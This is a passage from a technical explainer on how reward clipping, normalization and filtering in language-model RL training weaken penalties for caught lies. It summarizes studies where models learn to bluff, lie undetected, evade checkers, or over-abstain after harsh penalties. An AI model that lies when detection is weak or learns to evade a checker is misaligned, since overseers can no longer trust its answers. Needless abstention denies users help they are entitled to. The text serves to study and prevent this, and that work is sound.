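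| Curve | Undetected lie | Honest answer | Caught lie | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −20 | 4.8% |
| Square root | 0.41 | 0 | −3.58 | 10.4% |
| Sigmoid | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 31.6% |
| Divide by 20, then sigmoid | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 5.1% |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.31 | −0.69 | −20.00 | 1.9% |

With the square-root curve, a penalty of about 85 brings the required rate back to 4.8%. No penalty can do that with the sigmoid unless the trainer first shrinks the rewards. The log-sigmoid lowers the required rate because it reduces the gain from a successful lie and keeps nearly all the penalty.

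### Why trainers limit rewards

Trainers use these limits because a reward model is an imperfect guide to what people want, and very high scores often go to answers that exploit its mistakes. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method that uses a second model, called the critic, to predict rewards. Without a limit, the reward model's scores kept rising while a separate judge increasingly preferred the answers the model gave before this training. On a standard set of instructions, after an adjustment for length, the trained model's answers won 0.1% of comparisons with the earlier ones without a limit and 70.8% with the sigmoid.

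Fu and colleagues tried capping scores at a maximum, such as 5, and found that lower caps also reduced reward hacking. Penalizing the model more heavily for moving away from its starting point had a similar effect.

The paper's explanation is that large rewards are hard for the critic to predict, and the critic's errors make the advantages unreliable, which leads to overly aggressive updates. The paper also includes a proof that if every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted total is at most 1 / (1 − γ)². But with the paper's discount factor of 0.999, that limit is a million, so the experiments are much better evidence than the proof.

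The benefit varied with the model and the training algorithm. Without the sigmoid, training also collapsed for the larger Gemma2-9B and for Llama3.1-8B, but Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with or without it. The sigmoid had a smaller effect under GRPO, which has no critic. Fu and colleagues also say that it did little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. It mainly kept the model good for longer, so the trainer did not have to stop at exactly the right moment. They tested only dialogue and do not know whether the results extend to reasoning tasks.

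Some limits on rewards failed. When Fu and colleagues clipped rewards to within one standard deviation of the running average, the trained model won none of its comparisons. One likely reason is that the upper limit rose with the scores. Fan and Yoon found reward hacking even with a fixed maximum of 1, because their grader gave credit for missing content. When they deleted the content a criterion required, two graders still gave credit 82% and 70% of the time.

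A ceiling of 5 does not affect an honesty penalty of 20, so the required detection rate stays at 4.8%. A floor could cap the penalty, so it matters whether training needs one as well. Fu and colleagues' experiments support the ceiling more directly than the floor. The log-sigmoid, which has a ceiling but no floor, gave a win rate of 47.6%, far better than 0.1% but worse than the sigmoid and slightly worse than no reinforcement learning. The two curves also used different reference scores, so the comparison does not show whether the missing floor made the log-sigmoid do worse than the sigmoid. It may have, because a rare, very low reward is also hard for a critic to predict.

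A trainer can keep much of the benefit of both by applying the sigmoid only to the reward model's score and handling the honesty penalty separately. In the example, an undetected lie then earns 0.73 and an honest answer 0.5. If the trainer sets the reward for a caught lie to −4.1 after applying the sigmoid, the required detection rate is again 4.8%. The rewards then range from −4.1 to 0.73, much narrower than the original −20 to 1.

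### Limits in current training software

Default settings differ between libraries. OpenRLHF is an open-source library for training language models, and its *RL Training Guide* for version 0.10.2 gives a default reward range of −10 to 10. The software applies this range before calculating advantages, so a caught lie scored at −20 is clipped to −10, and the detection rate needed to deter lying rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. Because a penalty of 10 fits within the range, a trainer who sees no problem with it may wrongly conclude that raising it to 20 will help.

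Clipping is optional in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, and the *RewardClipping* page lists no default upper or lower limit. The reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3 has a tool that normalizes rewards by default and has a separate setting for their maximum size. A trainer may add this tool to normalize rewards and get clipping as well.

Filtering can remove the penalty. OpenRLHF has an optional filter that drops samples whose scores fall outside a chosen range, and its main example uses a range of 0 to 1. The filter score can differ from the reward, but the sample code in OpenRLHF's guide uses the same number for both. If a trainer copies that code and gives caught lies a reward of −20, the filter can discard them before the update. The only lies the model then learns from are the ones that succeeded. The trainer can prevent this by giving the filter a separate score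 that stays within the range.

Other limits apply to the update itself. A training library's settings file may contain several options with "clip" in their names, most of which have nothing to do with the reward. Zeng, Fu and colleagues, in *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms*, describe one in the AReaL library that limits how far a batch of answers can move the probability of each word, by default to about 20% in either direction. A larger penalty may reach that limit sooner, but it has little further effect after that. OpenRLHF also offers a separate limit for answers with negative advantages, which include lies that were caught.

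Most trainers also limit the overall size of each update, which is called gradient clipping. If a heavily penalized lie makes an update ten times larger than the limit, the software divides the whole update by ten, weakening the penalty and everything else the model would have learned from that batch. Batches in which the checker missed every lie may produce smaller updates that are left unchanged, so gradient clipping can increase the weight of frequent small rewards for lying relative to a rare large penalty.

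GRPO usually divides by the spread of rewards, which can also shrink the penalty. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an option to turn this division off.

### Checking a training pipeline

A trainer can find most of these limits in an afternoon by running a few made-up answers through the software that will run the real training.

1. Write down the intended rewards for an undetected lie, an honest answer and a caught lie. Calculate the detection rate they require, and compare it with the share of lies that the checker catches.
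2. List every grader and reward term, with its lowest and highest possible value. Note whether the software clips each term separately or only the total.
3. Run one invented answer of each kind through the software and record its reward after every step. Recalculate the required detection rate from the values that the software uses to compute advantages.
4. Double the stated penalty and run the caught lie again. If its final reward stays the same, a limit is blocking the increase. If it changes by much less than expected, look for a curve such as the sigmoid.
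5. Add a second and a third false statement to the caught lie. If the reward stops falling, the answer has reached a floor.
6. Put the caught lie in a group with honest answers and check that it is still there when the software calculates the update. Then compare the size of the update before and after gradient clipping.
7. If the required detection rate is now higher than the checker can manage, try rescaling all the rewards or moving the penalty to after the clip. Then repeat the test, because a later step may have its own limit.

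## Checking what normalization does to a penalty

A penalty can get through without being clipped and still lose most of its effect when the software converts rewards into advantages. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, a step the earlier examples left out. A very large penalty also raises that standard deviation, which cancels much of the increase in the penalty.

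The groups below are worked examples derived from the formula for the advantage, not results of training. They assume that each answer gets a single reward, that nothing clips the reward or the advantage, and that the software divides by the population standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean). The calculations ignore the tiny constant that software often adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

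### The largest possible advantage

When a group of G answers do not all have the same reward, their standardized advantages add up to zero and the squares of those advantages add up to G. Suppose one answer has an advantage of A. The other G − 1 advantages then add up to −A, and their squares add up to at least A² / (G − 1), which is the total when those advantages are all equal. So

A² + A² / (G − 1) ≤ G

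which simplifies to

|A| ≤ √(G − 1)

For a group of eight, the limit is about 2.65, and an answer reaches it when the other seven all have the same reward. The limit is 3.87 for a group of 16 and 7.94 for a group of 64. Some software divides by the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger, so the limit for eight answers drops to 2.47.

In a group of eight, no penalty can push a caught lie's advantage below −2.65. This limit follows from the arithmetic of normalization, so a trainer will not find it in a settings file.

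### One caught lie in a mixed group

Suppose a group contains four right answers that earn 1, three honest wrong answers that earn 0 and one caught lie that earns −F.

| F | Caught lie | Honest wrong answer | Right answer | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.98 | −0.54 | +0.90 | 1.44 |
| 10 | −2.62 | +0.21 | +0.50 | 0.28 |
| 100 | −2.65 | +0.36 | +0.39 | 0.03 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 strengthens the push against the lie by only about a third, but it shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers by 98%. The division preserves the proportions the trainer set within the group, so with a penalty of 100, the lie is still 100 times as far below a wrong answer as a right answer is above it. Since the lie's advantage can hardly grow, keeping those proportions requires shrinking the gap between right and wrong answers.

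With mean-centring alone, the lie's advantage is −1.38, −9.25 or −88, and the gap between a right answer and an honest wrong one is always 1. With either method, an honest wrong answer gets a positive advantage once F exceeds 4, because the lie's penalty then pulls the group's average below zero.

How much this matters depends on how many groups contain a caught lie. If 1% of all answers are caught lies, spread at random, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one, and the model can still learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in the other 92%. At 10%, 57% of groups contain one, and a penalty of 100 would remove more than half of what the model would otherwise learn about accuracy.

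### One lie among seven equal honest answers

Now suppose that seven honest answers all earn h, and the eighth answer is a lie that earns u if the checker misses it and −F if the checker catches it. As before, u is more than h, and −F is less. The lie is the only answer with a different reward, so its advantage is always at the limit: +2.65 if the checker misses it and −2.65 if the checker catches it. If the checker catches a share q of lies, the average is

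(1 − q) × 2.65 − q × 2.65 = 2.65 × (1 − 2q)

This is negative only if q is above one half. None of the three rewards appears in the formula, so the checker must catch more than half of lies whether the penalty is 1 or a million.

With mean-centring, F still affects the advantages. The coding model from earlier earns 1 for an undetected false report and 0.2 for admitting failure. With a penalty of 15, the checker needs to catch only 5% of false reports to remove the incentive to lie. Suppose it catches 10% of them, and that there are 100 groups, each with one false report and seven honest ones. The table shows the total advantage of the false reports.

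| Method | 90 groups where the checker misses it | 10 groups where the checker catches it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centring | 90 × 0.7 = 63 | 10 × −13.3 = −133 | −70 |
| Standardization | 90 × 2.65 = 238 | 10 × −2.65 = −26 | +212 |

With the same rewards and the same checker, mean-centring discourages false reports here, while standardization encourages them. Replacing some detection with a larger fine, as Becker proposed, relies on a few large losses outweighing many small gains. This doesn't work in these groups after standardization, because dividing by the standard deviation makes every loss the same size as every gain.

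The division helps when the penalty is too small. With a penalty of 0, mean-centring requires the checker to catch 80% of the coding model's false reports, but standardization still requires only 50%. A trainer whose checker catches 60% of them and who cannot raise the penalty would do better to keep the division.

F regains some influence when a group contains several lies, because the checker may catch some and miss others. The next table gives the detection rate at which the lies' advantages add up to zero on average. It uses the coding model's rewards and assumes that the checker catches each lie independently.

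| Lies in a group of eight | Mean-centring, F = 15 | Standardization, F = 15 | Standardization, limit as F grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 5% | 36% | 35% |
| 4 | 5% | 26% | 25% |
| 7 | 5% | 24% | 22% |

A penalty of 15 has nearly the same effect as any larger one. Larger groups reduce the problem if each contains several caught lies, because the spread is then similar across groups. But if one answer in ten is a lie and the checker catches 5% of lies, a group needs 200 answers to contain even one caught lie on average.

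### An effective penalty of one

The same arithmetic applies to a penalty for wrong answers. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. When a model abstains nearly all the time, a group contains at most one answer. That answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever λ is. Training therefore proceeds as if λ were 1, and the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

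If the trainer sets λ to 4.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right. In groups with so few answers, the division also encourages it to answer when it is between 50% and 82% likely to be right, even though the penalty was meant to discourage such doubtful answers.

Che and colleagues checked this by calculating the average push over every possible group for values of λ from 1 to 9. They also trained a four-parameter component on top of a language model with fixed parameters, using groups of 64 and 256 answers. In both the calculation and the training, λ did not affect the push when groups averaged fewer than about one real attempt.

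When groups contain many attempted answers, the confidence threshold returns to the value the trainer set, but a harsher penalty still adds little. In one calculation, the model attempted an answer in 5% of its responses, in groups of 256, and had a 30% chance of being right. Raising the penalty λ from 9 to 200 strengthened the push towards abstaining by only 6%.

These two effects can trap a model between answering and abstaining. If it would get a question right 70% of the time and λ is 4.5, training pushes it to abstain while it answers often, as the rule intends, but pushes it to answer again once its answers become rare. Che and colleagues show that a model that can adjust its behaviour on each question separately settles into giving on the order of one answer per group. The group size then determines how often it answers, and the penalty has little effect.

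The division may also explain a failed experiment. A trainer might want a single model that is cautious or bold depending on a confidence threshold in the prompt. Wu and colleagues tried to train one in 2025 by setting the penalty for each prompt from its threshold, but the model hallucinated about as often at every threshold. He and colleagues point out that most groups contained only one or two different rewards. If a share s of the answers in a group gets the higher of two rewards, the standardized advantages are

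higher reward: √((1 − s) / s)

lower reward: −√(s / (1 − s))

The advantages here do not depend on the reward values, so a wrong answer has the same advantage under a penalty of 1 as under a penalty of 9. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Such groups were rare at the start of training and became rarer.

To test this, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, with and without the division. With the division, the model abstained about equally often at thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90%. Without it, the model abstained on about 19% of test questions at the lowest threshold and 49% at the highest, and its accuracy on questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. Doubling the group size to 16 did not fix the earlier method. They ran each setting only once, but the difference is large and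 in line with what the formula predicts.

The division can also help honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated its effect on a task in which a bluff receives a fixed reward and an honest answer is rewarded only if its supporting evidence passes a check. About 77% of their model's evidence passed. With mean-centring, the reward for a successful honest answer had to be about 1.3 times the reward for a bluff before training favoured honesty. With the division, it only had to be slightly larger than the reward for a bluff.

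This is because the success rate varied from problem to problem, and in many groups every honest answer passed. If honesty gets only a slightly higher reward than bluffing, the rewards in such a group are nearly equal, and dividing by their small spread turns a slight preference for honesty into a large update. This prediction is untested, because all the training runs leave out the division.

In each of these cases, standardization gives more weight to how often one kind of answer outscores another and less to by how much. This weakens a rare, heavy penalty for lying, but it can help an honest answer that usually earns slightly more than the lie.

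### Groups that teach nothing

Groups with identical rewards teach the model nothing, and dropping the division does not change that. Bay and Yearick give the chance of such a group when a checker marks answers only right or wrong. If the model is right with probability c, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability

c^G + (1 − c)^G

In a group of eight answers, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is under 1% when the model is right half the time and 66% when it is right 5% or 95% of the time. Bay and Yearick made the same calculation for Big-Math, a collection of about 215,600 problems with measured success rates, and found that the model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight.

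The same problem arises when a model nearly always lies on some prompt. If 99% of its answers to that prompt are lies, 92% of groups of eight answers will contain only lies.

If the checker catches only some of the lies in such a group, the group does produce an update, which favours the missed lies. Suppose all eight answers are false reports from the coding model, the penalty is 15 and the checker catches three. With mean-centring, each caught lie has an advantage of −10 and each missed lie has +6, and a larger penalty would widen this difference. Standardization fixes the advantages at −1.29 and +0.77, whatever the penalty.

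If the checker misses lies at random, these pushes cancel out over many groups. But if the missed lies share some feature, such as vaguer wording, the model can learn that feature even if no honest answer is ever rewarded. Raising F for a prompt on which the model always lies may therefore make the model learn to evade the checker sooner.

Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), a variant of GRPO, replaces unanimous groups with newly sampled ones, so each update contains more useful groups. But Che and colleagues prove that discarding groups with no signal leaves the average push per sampled answer unchanged. DAPO therefore cannot restore a penalty that the division has reduced to one. For a prompt on which the model always lies, it drops the groups in which the checker caught every lie and keeps those in which the checker missed some.

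### Dropping the division

The simplest remedy is to stop dividing, as Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") does. According to Bay and Yearick, its designers objected that the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, a concern unrelated to honesty. With the division, a group with one right answer in eight produces an update 66% as strong as an evenly split group's, if the contrast between right and wrong answers is otherwise the same. Without the division, the update is 44% as strong.

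Dr. GRPO preserves the ratio the trainer set between the penalty for a caught lie and the gain from a successful one. If the penalty is 19 times the gain, the caught lie's advantage is 19 times as large as the successful lie's, even when the two occur in different groups. The earlier formula for the required detection rate therefore applies again.

However, large penalties can make training unstable without the division. When He and colleagues removed it and kept the full penalty for wrong answers, the model soon learned to behave differently at different thresholds, but its abstention rate swung sharply. When they shrank the rewards so that the penalty never exceeded 1, training was steadier but the model barely distinguished between the thresholds. Both schemes had the correct ratio of penalty to reward, so the size of the penalty matters as well as the ratio.

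Gradient clipping can also reduce the benefit, because it shrinks the largest updates, and a batch with a heavily penalized lie now produces one of them.

A model can also fail to learn from a small reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a small model to call software tools. It received a reward between −3 and 3 for the correctness of its call and another of 0 or 1 for using the right format. Before training, about 5% of its answers had the right format. Standard GRPO raised this to 76%, but GRPO without the division reduced it to zero, on average over five runs.

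The paper attributes this to unstable training. Another possible cause is the difference in size between the two rewards. When the answers in a group differ only in format, the division enlarges a difference of 1. Without the division, that difference stays small compared with the gaps in the other reward. A modest honesty penalty could likewise have too little effect beside a large task reward. But He and colleagues found almost no change in accuracy when they removed the division from ordinary training with a single right-or-wrong reward (58.5% with it and 58.2% without). The format result is therefore a reason to test removing the division with the actual mix of rewards, but not to avoid removing it in general.

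A penalty that is not scaled down by normalization can also over-deter. Che and colleagues trained a whole language model without the normalizing division, on a mixture of easy and hard questions for which answering everything would lose points. On 500 questions from the easy group, the median probability that the model would answer fell from almost 100% to under 1% within ten updates, although it was still right at least 94% of the time when made to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the penalty on the hard questions had deterred it from answering questions it could get right.

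### Normalizing each reward separately

Many trainers add an honesty penalty to other rewards and standardize the total. Liu and colleagues show that this can lose information, using groups of two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Standardizing totals of 0 and 1 gives the same advantages as standardizing totals of 0 and 2, so an answer that satisfies both aims gets no more credit than one that satisfies only one.

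Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) first standardizes each reward within the group. It then multiplies each result by a weight, adds them up and rescales the totals across the whole batch.

Normalizing accuracy and honesty as separate rewards solves the problem of a penalty that crowds out accuracy. In the earlier group of four right answers, three honest wrong ones and one caught lie, accuracy contributes +1 to each right answer and −1 to each of the others. An honesty reward with weight w contributes −2.65w to the lie and +0.38w to every other answer. Before the final rescaling, the gap between right and honest wrong answers is therefore 2, however large w is.

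After standardization, an honesty reward of −1 for a caught lie has the same effect as one of −100, because the penalty size F cancels. The weight on the reward now determines how strongly the penalty counts. A trainer who doubles F and sees no change has therefore not necessarily reached a clipping limit.

To see how the weight relates to detection, suppose the coding model's task reward is 1 for a missed false report, 0.2 for an honest admission and 0 for a caught false report, which also incurs a separate penalty. In a group with one false report and seven admissions, the false report's advantage before rescaling is 2.65 if the checker misses it and −2.65 × (1 + w) if the checker catches it. Honesty comes out ahead on average when

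q > 1 / (2 + w)

With a weight of 1, the checker must catch a third of false reports, and with a weight of 18, it must catch 5%. The trainer can therefore make up for weaker detection with harsher punishment again, but by raising the weight. The formula does not contain the gain from lying, so a lie that earns slightly more than honesty needs as much deterrence as one that earns far more.

GDPO also makes the penalty for each lie depend on how many others the checker catches in the same group. One caught lie in a group of eight gets −2.65w from the honesty reward, but if the checker catches four, each gets only −w.

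MO-GRPO, another variant for training with several rewards, divides each reward by its own spread before adding them. F cancels for the same reason, so a trainer needs an explicit weight to make honesty count for more.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, GDPO generally did better than standard GRPO. On the tool-calling task, 81% of answers were in the right format with GDPO, compared with 76% with GRPO, and average accuracy was 33%, compared with 30%. But changing the reward weights did not reliably change behaviour. In a mathematics task, they rewarded a model for correct answers and for staying within a length limit, and the length limit was much easier to learn. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly affected how often the model exceeded the limit, while cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

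Behaviour followed the weights more closely when the model earned the length reward only for correct answers. A trainer can do something similar for honesty by withholding the task reward for caught lies, as in the coding example. If the model kept the task reward for a caught lie, the required detection rate would be 1 / w, and a weight of 1 would never be enough.

### Scaling over a longer run

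A trainer who needs to control the size of updates can divide advantages by a number that changes slowly. PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues developed for Atari games, tracks the typical size of its training targets over many updates. It was designed for a program that predicts future reward. GRPO makes no such predictions, but a trainer could still divide its mean-centred advantages by a similar running estimate.

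Caught and missed lies then have nearly the same divisor, even in different groups. This preserves the ratio of the penalty to the gain, so the coding model needs the same 5% detection rate as under mean-centring. This assumes that the running figure changes little from group to group.

A very large penalty still weakens the effect of the other rewards. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a caught lie, and the rest are split evenly between rewards of 1 and 0. The table shows each reward minus the long-run average, divided by the long-run standard deviation.

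| F | Caught lie | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | 1.99 |
| 10 | −17.5 | 1.67 |
| 100 | −31.2 | 0.31 |

The formula for a group of eight also applies to a record of 1,000 answers, so the lie's advantage is again limited, this time to about 31.6. A penalty of 10 stays well within that limit and removes little of the accuracy signal, but a penalty of 100 removes most of that signal throughout training.

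The divisor is a running figure, so it also lags behind changes in the model's behavior and in how many lies the checker catches. If the checker suddenly starts to catch many lies, the first updates are too large because the divisor is still too small. After the model has mostly stopped lying, the divisor shrinks, and the next caught lie produces a larger update than the same lie would have earlier.

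The next table compares the methods for a group with one false report from the coding model and seven honest admissions.

| Method | Detection needed, F = 1 | Detection needed, F = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 50% | 50% |
| Dr. GRPO | 40% | 5% |
| GDPO, honesty weight 1 | 33% | 33% |
| GDPO, honesty weight 18 | 5% | 5% |
| Slowly changing divisor | 40% | 5% |

A trainer using unfamiliar software can find the equivalent figures from two invented groups. Each should contain seven honest answers and one lie, which the checker misses in the first group and catches in the second. Both groups should go through the software in the same batch, in case it also rescales across batches. If the missed lie has an advantage of M and the caught lie has an advantage of −C, the detection rate needed is

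M / (M + C)

Repeating the test with a larger F shows whether the size of the penalty still matters. If the result stays at 50%, the software is dividing by the group's spread. If it stays at another figure, the software may be standardizing the honesty reward separately, or an earlier clip may be limiting the penalty. The trainer should then repeat the test with two, four and seven lies in a group, because standardization hides the penalty most when there is only one lie.

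## Testing whether the penalty holds during training

Running invented answers through the software shows what happens to a penalty in one update. A real training run makes many updates, and both the model's answers and the share of lies that the checker catches change along the way. The formulas treat that share as fixed. A penalty may therefore work at the start but be too weak a hundred steps later, or look disastrous early on but turn out fine.

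### Tasks in which a bluff always pays

Bottman and Oblomkov trained small language models on tasks in which one of the two possible verdicts earns a reward without any check. Their code task is the earlier example of a model that must judge whether a program is correct. Half the programs work, and the other half are copies with one change that makes them fail a hidden test. The rewards are:

- b for answering "correct", whether or not it is true;
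- r for answering "buggy" with an input that exposes the bug;
- 0 for answering "buggy" with an input that does not.

On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest answer earns r only if the model finds a suitable input, which it does with probability p. Since the checker never catches the bluff, the researchers varied the reward for honesty instead of a penalty. In a mean-centred group, training favours honest answers when p × r is greater than b, or

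p × r / b > 1

One of the code models found a suitable input 73.5% of the time and earned 0.3 for a bluff, so r had to exceed about 0.41.

The main experiments used a logic task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. It can support "yes" with a proof and "no" with a complete list of what does follow. A trainer could check both answers, but Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of b for "yes" without a valid proof, to imitate the code task under tighter control. The problems had proofs two or three levels deep. Some models also received extra training that rewarded only valid evidence, which raised p before the experiment began. A third task used school maths problems, with "I don't know" as the answer that always earns a reward.

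They measured p before the main training and then trained models at different values of p × r / b. They counted a run as surviving if the model still gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the test problems where it could have bluffed, and as collapsed if it gave that verdict on 20% or fewer. For each side of the threshold, the table gives the closest ratio at which every run with the checker had the same outcome.

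| Task and model | p | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two levels, extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three levels, extra training | 0.77 | no collapses | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

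No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which is a good result for a prediction that uses only one measurement of the model and no fitted constants. But the evidence is weaker than it may appear from the table, because most entries are based on one run each, the ranges for code are wide, and the largest model had 3.8 billion parameters.

The models that collapsed on the two-level logic task seem to have kept the information they needed to answer honestly, which makes their false answers look much more like lies than mistakes. Before the main training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier that used the model's internal activations to tell the two kinds of problem apart. They later applied it to ten collapsed models, which now answered "yes" to nearly everything. Given one problem of each kind, the classifier still ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

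### Why equal payoffs can end differently

For comparison, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that gave the reward r for an honest verdict with probability p, regardless of the evidence. Both schemes therefore had the same expected payoffs when training began.

In one set of runs on the two-level logic task, a bluff earned 0.6 and a successful honest answer earned 0.737. With p at 0.77, an honest answer earned about 0.57 on average, slightly less than a bluff. Honesty in all four models trained with the checker first fell to between 6% and 48%, but after 160 steps it had risen back to between 68% and 85%. The four models trained with the lottery ended at 1% honesty or less.

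The difference arose because the checker rewarded only valid evidence. With practice, the model learned to produce better evidence, and its success rate rose to about 87%. An honest answer then received an average reward of about 0.64, more than a bluff received. Most of the increase in the success rate was real improvement rather than the model avoiding problems it found hard. The lottery rewarded bad evidence as often as good evidence, so the success rate did not change and honest answers never became more rewarding than bluffs.

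Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race in which honest answers have to improve before bluffs replace them, since a model cannot learn from answers it no longer gives. At a ratio of 0.80, bluffs replaced honest answers even in the models with the checker. At 0.93, two runs looked alike for the first 30 steps, but after 100 steps one model was 76% honest and the other 35%. A single run near the threshold is therefore weak evidence of whether a reward scheme works.

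Before running the models on the three-level task at a ratio of 0.92, they wrote down a forecast that each model with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that every model with the lottery would collapse. None of the three models with the checker survived, but they ended at 20% to 47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less for the models with the lottery.

A risk-neutral offender in Becker's model is indifferent between two policies with the same expected payoff. In training, the two are interchangeable at most at the start, because the payoffs affect what the model gets better at. A trainer who calculates the expected rewards before a run learns only which way training will first push the model, and needs to measure them again during the run.

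### Too much reward for finding bugs

On the code task, setting the ratio very high to protect honesty made both models worse at recognizing programs that work.

| Model and ratio | Buggy programs called buggy | Working programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen, 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| Qwen, 2 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen, 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi, before training | 65% | 74% |
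| Phi, 1.25 | 49% | 94% |
| Phi, 2 | 66% | 78% |
| Phi, 3 | 87% | 52% |

The figures are from the end of each run, after 200 steps for Phi at a ratio of 1.25 and 100 steps for the others. At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the working programs buggy. Averaged over working and buggy programs, Qwen's accuracy fell from 73% before training to 69%, and Phi was no more accurate than before training. This is over-deterrence, in which the payoffs discouraged the correct answer along with the bluff because both are the same word.

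Such false accusations earn no reward, since no input can expose a bug that does not exist. The models learned to make them anyway because an update on one program also changes their answers to others. Bottman and Oblomkov found before training that, in both models, an update on a working program changed the verdict on buggy programs nearly as much as an update on another buggy program did. Each working program therefore pushes the model towards answering "correct", and each buggy one pushes it towards "buggy" when honesty earns more reward.

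To allow for this pull, they add a term to the condition for the next update to favour honesty:

p × r / b > 1 + κ

For the code task, κ is the product of two numbers. The first measures how far updates on working programs carry over to buggy ones, relative to updates on other buggy programs. The second is the number of undecided working programs divided by the number of undecided buggy ones, with more weight on programs where the model's verdicts are closer to evenly split. For Qwen they were 0.89 and 1.04 before training, so κ was about 0.92. The p in this formula also gives more weight to undecided programs; in terms of the ordinary p, the ratio has to exceed about 2.1. As the model settles on "correct" for the working programs, their groups become unanimous and stop producing updates, so κ falls towards zero.

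This explains the run at a ratio of 1.25. The share of buggy programs that Qwen called buggy dropped from 66% to zero, then climbed to 39% and was still rising when training stopped. The same measurements indicate that results on working programs start to worsen at a ratio of about 2.2. That leaves almost no room between a reward that is too low to help from the start and one that is too high. The runs at 2 and 3 are consistent with this, but each model had only one run at each ratio.

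A single measure of honesty can be misleading. In another run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen only on buggy programs, at a ratio of 1.25. Within 20 steps it labeled all buggy test programs as buggy, but by step 30 it also labeled every working program as buggy.

### When a penalty makes a model stop answering

The maths runs used the earlier penalty of λ for a wrong answer. For this model, which started at 70% accuracy, answering and abstaining give the same average reward when λ is 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov trained it for 100 steps with penalties above and below that value.

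| λ | Multiple of 2.34 | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | at least 99% in both runs |

Before training, the model abstained on 2% of the test problems. With a penalty of 2.93, it should have stopped answering if its accuracy had stayed at 70%, but its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps, so answering again earned more reward on average than abstaining. With a penalty of 9.38, it needed 90% accuracy for answering to be the better choice. It reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other before it almost stopped answering. By the end, it abstained even on the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

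If rewards are clipped at −1, a stated penalty of 9.38 acts as a penalty of 1, which is below the threshold of 2.34. Judging by the runs with penalties of 0.59 and 1.88, the model would keep answering nearly everything, including problems it was likely to get wrong. The trainer would have to rescale all three rewards to make it more cautious. In this case, the cap would also have prevented the collapse.

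A penalty of 1 can be enough to remove many errors when a model has some idea of which answers are wrong. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained versions of the same model on competition maths problems with different penalties. With no penalty, the model got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, so it avoided about five errors for every right answer it gave up. With a penalty of 10, it got about 63% right and 2.75% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each error avoided. Whether that is over-deterrence depends on how much an error harms the people who use the model. If an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, giving up seven right answers to avoid one error is still worthwhile.

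Over-deterrence can also be temporary. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a smaller model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 10. Around step 80 it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them, but still on more than 95% of the hard ones. If the run had stopped at step 80, the penalty would have seemed far too large. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything and did not recover.

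Mohamadi and colleagues think the model was learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that, as with their own models, the outcome may have depended on timing, with accuracy improving just before answering stopped. Once a model stops answering, little in training pushes it to start again. In the collapse that Che and colleagues produced, the update from the reward had fallen to exactly zero by the end. Their training also included a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, which might have restored answering, but its effect on the choice between answering and abstaining had almost vanished too.

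### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave directly tested payoffs for lying. They used the same values as the first worked example of a penalized lie: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a caught lie. The simple formula gives a threshold of (2 − 1) / (2 + 1), so catching more than a third of lies should be enough to deter lying.

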